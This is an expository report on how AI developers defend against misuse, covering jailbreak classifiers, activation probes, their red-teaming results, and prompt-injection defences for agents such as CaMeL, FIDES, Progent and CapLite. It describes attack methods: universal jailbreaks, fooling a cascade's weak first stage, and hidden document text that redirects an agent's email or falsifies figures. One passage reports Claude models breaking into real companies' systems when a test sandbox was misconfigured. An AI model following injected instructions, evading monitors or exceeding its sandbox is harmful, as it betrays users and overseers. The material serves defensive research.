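Anthropic compared the designs by paying people to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one of the 2 found against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

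These counts support the argument about missing context, but two is a very small number. If both designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four.

### Sending only suspicious conversations to the costly classifier

A cascade reduces the cost. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a better one. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, set out the arithmetic:

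total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. They ignore attacks here because these make up a negligible share of traffic.

If a second-stage classifier costs 25% as much to run as the main model, running it on every conversation would add 25% to the bill. If a first stage escalates only 5.5% of traffic to it, the second stage adds 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.4%. Using a probe as the first stage, at the illustrative cost of 0.1% given by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, brings the total to about 1.5%. If the probe escalated 30% of traffic, the total would be 7.6%.

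The operator can tolerate many more false alarms from the first stage than from a classifier that blocks on its own, because harmless users don't notice when the first stage escalates their conversations. The operator can therefore set a low threshold and accept a fairly weak classifier.

Anthropic's first cascade used an exchange classifier at each stage. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the cascade averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Any large further saving therefore had to come from a first stage that used less compute. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though a more efficient second-stage model accounts for a threefold reduction by itself. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities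 in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier.

A cascade also lets attackers target its weaker first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets that stage to confidently classify a prompt as harmless, the stronger classifier will never receive it.

### A classifier that reads activations

A probe needs much less compute as a first stage. The 2025 experiments tested probes on prompts about biological weapons. The simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage had little effect on the average of a long text. A probe that scored each token and kept a moving average did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier a quarter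 of the main model's size, and used 4.25% of the main model's compute in an illustrative estimate. Nobody had attacked any of these monitors directly, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cautioned that probes might prove weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack.

Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a probe that reads every layer. For each token *t*, the software joins the activations from all layers into one long list, *ψ*ₜ, and computes a score called a logit:

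*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*.

*W* holds one learned weight for each activation in the list, *b* is a learned constant, and the dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), turns the logit into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, computing the logit takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

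One odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless conversation. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*, with *M* = 16.

The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit with the previous average, so it only has to store one number between tokens.

The researchers also had to deal with harmful conversations that start innocently. If two conversations share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Their loss function gives each position a weight that depends on how harmful the probe rates it:

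loss = the sum of *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)) for *t* = *M* to *T*,

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / (the sum of exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*) for *s* = *M* to *T*).

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the exchange, *y* is 1 if the exchange as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *s* runs over the same positions as *t*. The temperature *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

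If the smoothed logits at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. The loss compares with an equally weighted one as follows.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe correctly rated the opening as harmless and the ending as harmful, and the weighted loss barely penalises these scores. The loss heavily penalises the same scores in the harmless exchange, where they include a confident false alarm that would have cut off the user's answer.

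Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe did worst with neither smoothing nor weighting, better with either one, and best with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. When the probe read all layers, attacks succeeded in about 1.4% of exchanges, and reading fewer layers gave worse results. The full probe beat the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, so scientists may get more false alarms than the 0.1% rate on WildChat suggests.

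Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the test, which tends to make results look better than they are. But they found that a plain average did almost as well.

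### The production system and its baselines

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system decides from a combined logit:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

The table compares the four designs, using Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

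| System | Compute cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

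The paper reports a 40-fold saving in compute relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the old pair, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates the added compute at roughly 1% of that used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but that earlier figure was an uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations, for classifiers trained on a different constitution. Anthropic's later version of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement over that version is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that were refused, so the share of harmless requests refused must be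 somewhat lower.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. This is the lowest rate of the four, but it rests on a single discovery. If the final system were no stronger than the old design, a result this good would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and four of the questions between campaigns. The counts therefore only suggest that the final system is more robust, though it certainly uses less compute.

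### Probes and monitors elsewhere

Google has put probes into its public Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Very long prompts were the main difficulty. The researchers trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed among harmless code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

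Taking the highest token score instead creates the opposite problem, because a few in a million harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues used a probe that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much.

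The researchers compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
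| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but its weakest results are on the attacks that a determined person would try. Google's team also built a cascade that accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the other prompts to Gemini Flash. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt and had a slightly lower overall error rate, though the uncertainties overlap.

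Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations, but the evidence for this is thin. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning worked on gpt-oss-20b even though its activations could be read.

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 systems first use a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute assesses whether the conversation is harmful. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead.

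Anthropic also has the main model review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the conversation was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is already in the model's memory. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but it can be workable for choosing what to investigate. The test measures agreement with another classifier, so it would not reveal harmful conversations that both missed. But since Anthropic began using the method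 in June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified.

All of these systems check one conversation at a time, but an attacker can spread a project across several conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic released for public testing in November. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests from business customers whose data Anthropic does not keep, and the conversations stay in the customers' own cloud storage.

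A firm that rents a model through an API usually has no access to its activations and must rely on the provider for probes, but a firm that runs an open-weight model can add its own. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) introduced a free software library that runs probes inside vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The operator can let a probe stop a reply before the next token, or run it alongside the model so that it only records scores and adds no delay. For probes that can stop replies, the operator also chooses whether the service continues or halts if the probe takes too long.

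### What it means that nobody found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation, which assumes that a novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. They also assume that an attacker as good as their best red-teamer gets a full answer from a guarded model 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over 50 steps, the novice's chance of success is 7.7% with an unguarded model (0.95⁵⁰) and about two in a million with a guarded one (0.77⁵⁰).

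The calculation shows why small losses of reliability can matter, but it overstates the protection. It treats the steps as independent and doesn't let the novice retry, whereas a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An attacker who already has most of the knowledge might also need only one answer, which a narrow jailbreak would be enough to get.

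Whether red-teamers find a universal jailbreak also depends on their skill and how long they search. Even if red-teamers of similar skill found one every 580 hours on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. More skilled people might be much faster. During the bounty for the earlier two-stage cascade, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in full detail, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers that took months of research to develop.

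Bounty hunters get grading or feedback that a real attacker would lack, and they don't risk losing their accounts. But they may stop once they have earned the reward, and a state could spend far more than $35,000, the largest prize on offer. Government specialists can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers access to its systems at several stages of development.

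The red-teaming results therefore support only the claim that a universal jailbreak of the final system would probably take an ordinary attacker many hours of skilled work. They provide much less evidence about narrow jailbreaks, which became a political issue in June 2026. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak that led the US government to act against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal".

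## The case for limiting what the model can do if a prompt gets through

Detectors, exchange classifiers and probes all estimate how likely a text is to be an attack, and an attacker needs only one wording that scores low. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through.

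Supporters of limiting what the model can do treat prompt injection as a problem of permission. An agent does most of its harm by acting, so they want ordinary code to decide which actions it may take, regardless of what a malicious document leads the model to attempt. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) look back at older attacks on databases and web pages and conclude that "detection lost and structure won", as when parameterised queries, rather than better detectors, ended SQL injection.

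The text of an email may not contain enough information to show whether it is an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Meta's two Prompt Guard detectors on 8,400 paired professional emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which asserted some authority in one and was neutral in the other. The detectors' AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random authority-asserting email above a random neutral one, ranged from 0.43 to 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. Meta did not build Prompt Guard 2 to flag such emails, but attackers can still send them.

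Waiting for better models may not help either. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on agents built from 19 models, found that greater capability did not by itself make an agent robust. It also found that classifiers designed for chat safety transferred poorly to text planted in an agent's surroundings.

### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send Anna the figures from this document." Someone has hidden a request in the document to send the figures to a stranger as well. The model reads the document, mistakes the request for a genuine instruction and proposes two emails. The code between the model and the mail server determines whether the second email is sent.

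The simplest protection is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. This agent needs to read a document and send an email. If the developer leaves out the tools for deleting files and making payments, no injection can use them. Narrow credentials apply the same principle on the server's side. If the agent is hijacked, an access token that opens one folder for ten minutes exposes much less than the user's password would.

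Removing the tools a task doesn't need blocks many prompt injections. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that has a model pick the necessary tools before the agent reads anything from outside. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. But the filter can't stop an injection that misuses a tool the task does need. If the user asks the agent to email Anna, for example, an injected prompt could still make it email a stranger.

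A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It has a similar weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The sandbox also has to be configured correctly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during four security tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic said it believed the intended isolation would have prevented this.

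The agent can also ask for the user's approval before it sends anything. A request to email an unknown address would expose the attack, provided the user reads the request.

A reference monitor is ordinary code outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which required that the monitor be impossible for programs to bypass or alter and small enough for people to verify. For this task, the policy could allow email only to Anna's address. The monitor would then block the email to the stranger, whether or not the document looked malicious. The hard part is writing the policy, since the user's next request will need a different one.

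### A rule about where data came from

One rule that covers many tasks is that data from an untrusted source may not determine a consequential action, such as sending an email or a payment. The rule derives from an integrity model that Biba published in 1977. As Narisetty and colleagues apply it, a language model that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may no longer authorise consequential actions.

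Costa and colleagues state the rule formally. Every piece of data carries a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The operation ⊔ combines labels, and the result is T only if all of them are T. Anything derived from an untrusted document is therefore untrusted too. Suppose the model proposes a tool call with *n* arguments. Let *ℓ*₀ be the label of the decision to make the call, which combines the labels of everything the model had read when it decided, and let *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ be the labels of the arguments. The monitor runs a consequential call only if

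*ℓ*₀ ⊔ *ℓ*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ = T.

This rule is too strict for an ordinary agent. It blocks the email to Anna as well as the one to the stranger, because the agent read the document before proposing either. When Costa and colleagues enforced such rules on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, with no attack under way, it completed 20% of messaging tasks, down from 93%.

CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both build on an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted text, such as the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "email-summary-1", without ever reading them.

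### CaMeL writes the plan before anyone opens the document

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 after finding a gap in the two-model design. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. When the quarantined model looks for the address, an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker.

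CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. It would handle the request about Anna as follows.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's sentence. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that opens the document, has the quarantined model extract the figures, looks up Anna's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
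3. The quarantined model reads the document, including the injected request. It can only return text, which the interpreter tags as coming from the document.
4. The interpreter gets Anna's address from the user's contacts, which the policy treats as trusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks that the recipient is trusted, and the email goes out.

The stranger receives nothing because the program has no line that sends anything to a stranger, and text in the document cannot add one. If the program had taken Anna's address from the document, the check in step 5 would have failed and CaMeL would have asked the user to approve the recipient.

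Willison also notes a privacy benefit. Extracting a figure is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's computer, and the company hosting the privileged model would never see the document.

CaMeL's developers also showed how to leak information from it indirectly, including by triggering errors in the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to Python, in which errors can change a program's course in ways that are hard to analyse in advance.

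### FIDES labels data as the agent works

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent choose one tool call at a time, as usual. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planning model has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For the request about Anna, the planning model opens the document, receives a variable name, asks a quarantined model to extract the figures into another variable, and puts that variable in the email.

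The decision to send and the recipient are both trusted, but the message body comes from the document. The strict rule would refuse the call because one argument is untrusted. FIDES therefore allows a looser policy for sending messages, which checks only that

*ℓ*₀ ⊔ *ℓ*(recipient) = T.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn what a document says. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting, the model must find out whether it does. The model can read the variable, but then everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. As a compromise, FIDES restricts the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the policy can let the agent act on the answer.

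A second set of labels protects secrets. Each piece of data carries the set *S* of people allowed to read it, and the agent may send it to a group of recipients *R* only if

*R* ⊆ *S*.

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. In the running example, this rule would stop the email to the stranger even if the integrity check had failed, as long as the document's label did not allow outsiders to read it. An operator can also allow calls that satisfy either rule instead of requiring both. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that data can then reach someone outside *S*, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision. For example, a user could deliberately send a confidential file to an outside lawyer.

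The labels follow data that the agent copies or processes, but they don't cover what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

### Progent checks each call against a list of rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and puts a monitor between the agent and its tools. Its policies are rules on tool names and arguments. For this task, one rule would allow reading the document and another would allow sending email to Anna's address. The monitor blocks any call that matches no rule, including the email to the stranger, and returns the reason to the agent so that it can continue and write to Anna.

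A language model drafts the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. But if the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, nobody knows which tools the task needs until the agent opens the email. So the model may propose changes to the policy as the agent works, and an injection could influence those changes.

Progent limits the damage by comparing the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

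*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas hold, makes the comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. If the document leads the model to add the stranger to the policy, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Progent does not track where arguments came from, which leaves a gap. Suppose the first policy allowed email to anyone, and the document then gave a stranger's address as Anna's. An update that limited email to that address would narrow the policy, so it would take effect without approval.

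### A false figure in the right email

Suppose the hidden text tells the model to overstate sales by 40% instead of changing the recipient. The quarantined model returns the false figure, and the software correctly labels it as coming from the document. The policy allows text from the document in the message body because the user asked for it, so Anna receives the false figure from a colleague she trusts.

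Costa and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an email tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. An operator could prevent both attacks by requiring every argument to be trusted, but then the agent could never send Anna any figure from the document. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as product descriptions that persuade a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Narisetty and colleagues expect this kind of harm to grow as people act on more text that agents write.

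Permission checks also don't protect against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself, or against theft of the model's weights. A prompt detector run alongside the checks might detect hidden text.

### How the designs score on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments with working tools and 97 user tasks. It pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and six attacker goals, which makes 240 of the 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the mailbox, calendar or bank account to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

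The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024 the best model completed less than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked it. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

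| Defence | Tested by | Agent's model | Attack success, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its developers | o3 | None with CaMeL, within its threat model | 84% and 77%, under attack |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 successful injections and 0 | 84% and 50%, no attack |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
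| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1%, under attack |

The FIDES percentages for completed tasks are averages across the four environments, calculated from the published results. AgentDojo's code counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that the policy had allowed those actions or blocked the harmful part. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo places its attacks. An operator would have to guess where attacks might appear, so the count of zero successful attacks reflects how FIDES performs with nearly ideal labels.

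FIDES loses the most on tasks where the agent has to follow what it reads, such as paying a bill from a file that specifies the amount and payee. These make up about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks but only 5% of the office ones. Costa and colleagues count many of these failures as the policy working as intended. Others came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. OpenAI's o1 made fewer such mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

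Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure for Progent by assuming a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When the initial policy stayed fixed for the whole run, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

### CapLite takes the rules out of the model's hands

CaMeL and Progent rely on a language model to write the program or policy that code then enforces. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) asked whether small open models, which people increasingly run on their own machines, can do this safely. They tested 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. They also tested IPIGuard, which fixes a graph of tool calls in advance, and DRIFT, which checks calls against a planned sequence and a list of allowed arguments. They ran each defence on 929 attacked cases per model, or 13,935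 across all the models, from a later version of AgentDojo.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Models with no successful attack | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 0 of 15 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 1 of 15 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 2 of 15 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 4 of 15 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
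| CaMeL | 20 | 12 of 15 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 15 of 15 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The small models wrote unsafe policies. Under Progent, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, and the same policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the consequential calls that agents attempted under attack. The attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 14.2% on the largest, because larger models follow injections more often and their policies don't offset this. On Llama 3.1 8B, IPIGuard let through 71 attacks, more than twice as many as succeeded with no defence. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks.

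CaMeL failed more safely. Its interpreter enforced its developers' policies, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks were on a single model. But many models could not write working programs, and 68% of runs on IBM's Granite 4.2 8B ended without one. Repeated repairs to the programs also explain much of the 93,700 tokens per run.

CapLite uses a small model for planning and writing, and leaves all permission decisions to code. The code derives its policy from the tools' descriptions. A tool whose name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search" is read-only, and one with a verb such as "send" or "pay" is a write tool, meaning that it changes something. The code refuses tools that it can't classify. It also classifies recipients, amounts, file identifiers and web addresses as authority fields, the arguments that decide whom or what an action affects. Message text and dates don't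 count as authority fields.

Suppose the user types, "Send anna@example.com the figures from this document."

1. A planner sees only this request and the tool descriptions. It commits to one email, addressed to anna@example.com, and no later step can add another.
2. A reader opens the document, using read-only tools. The injected request may persuade it to look up other things, but it has no tool for sending email.
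3. For any value that the plan left open, code extracts candidates from what the reader found, and the model picks one. The model cannot write a value of its own.
4. The model writes the message body.
5. A mediator, which is ordinary code, checks the call and sends the email.

Write *G*(*q*) for the set of exact values and phrases in the user's request *q*. The mediator runs a write call only if the planner committed to it before reading anything, and

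*a* ∈ *G*(*q*) for every authority argument *a*,

unless the user has confirmed the value. This is a stricter version of the integrity rule, because it trusts only what the user typed. The mediator also applies it to web addresses in read-only calls, since an agent can leak data just by visiting an address that an attacker chose.

No attack succeeded in the 13,935 cases. CapLite agents carried out at least one write in 24.4% of these cases, close to CaMeL's 26.2%, so the agents were not avoiding attacks by doing nothing. Both conditions mattered in tests on eight models, where 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when Xu and colleagues removed the mediator, and 53 succeeded when they let the planner add writes after reading.

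CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, close to CaMeL's 27.2%, but the results varied widely by model. CapLite was 21 points ahead on Granite, which rarely produced a program for CaMeL. CaMeL was 13.5 points ahead on Gemma 4 12B, which writes programs reliably, because a program can repeat steps and act on intermediate results. CaMeL may well be the better choice with a capable model. CapLite has a clearer advantage in token use, as it used 18% of CaMeL's tokens and fewer than an agent with no defence.

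CapLite does not constrain the message body, so Anna could still receive a false figure. Injected text can also change dates and the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 cases per model from the attack count because the attacker's only goal was to put a particular sentence in that answer, which CapLite does not defend against.

### Less useful agents and tired users

All of these designs make agents less useful. Under attack, agents' task completion rate was 21 percentage points lower with CapLite than with no defence. The main cause was weak planning. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan left out an action the task needed. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 14 researchers whose patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which the researchers consider a worthwhile trade for security.

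Supporters reply that better models shrink the loss. CaMeL's seven-point loss with o3 and the improvement in FIDES with o1 are consistent with this. However, AgentDojo's tasks may be unusually easy to restrict. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced more open-ended tasks and found that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks did much worse on them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that injections succeed most often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever some text says, which is a common way to delegate. The integrity rule blocks these requests, so the users most exposed to injection would also lose the most from the rule.

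Asking the user for approval can rescue some of these tasks, but people who are asked constantly start to approve everything. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. The obvious remedy is to ask less often, and in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. CapLite would ask more often in everyday use. If the user had typed "Anna" without an address, the agent would have found the address in the contacts, which CapLite does not trust, and would have had to ask. Xu and colleagues left such requests unanswered and counted those runs as failures.

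### Who maintains the rules, and who has attacked them

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still does not fully understand Amazon's cloud permission system, and doubts that ordinary users will do better. Progent has a model write the policies, which worked well with GPT-4o and badly with small models. CapLite's policies need no upkeep as long as the tools have clear descriptions. Its code classified all 74 AgentDojo tools correctly, and an unfamiliar verb makes the agent less useful but not less safe. Mistakes in labelling data can be more dangerous. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The labels are also wrong from the start if a user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

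In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues objected mainly to how these systems had been tested. Most published results came from static attacks, and many detectors had also looked strong against those until attackers adapted. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks themselves, but nobody had run an independent, standardised test of these systems.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran such a test on Progent. Their injections described the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to fool the model that updates the policy. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard ones. The softer wording probably made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may owe as much to a weak attack as to Progent. The test used one 7-billion-parameter model and eight tasks in each of three environments, and in one environment no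 attack worked even without Progent. With Progent, the agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Ma and colleagues tested defences against a program that rewrites its injections according to which ones succeed. Five defences on a GPT-4o-mini agent had kept the success rate of standard attacks close to zero, but only Progent still did so against the rewritten ones. Xu and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against CapLite, and neither succeeded in any of 272 attempts. They argue that rewording an injection can't defeat CapLite, because its guarantee holds even if the model obeys every injected instruction.

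That argument is sound for the actions the rules cover, provided the code has no bugs and the tool descriptions are accurate. An attacker who understands the rules would look for a goal that the permitted actions can achieve, such as changing the figure in Anna's email. Narisetty and colleagues did not try this kind of attack, but they name it as the next one to test.

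## The case for securing the weights and the machines that run them

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without detectors, exchange classifiers or reference monitors. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a May 2025 announcement of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, gives this as the reason for protecting the weights as well as screening prompts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power.

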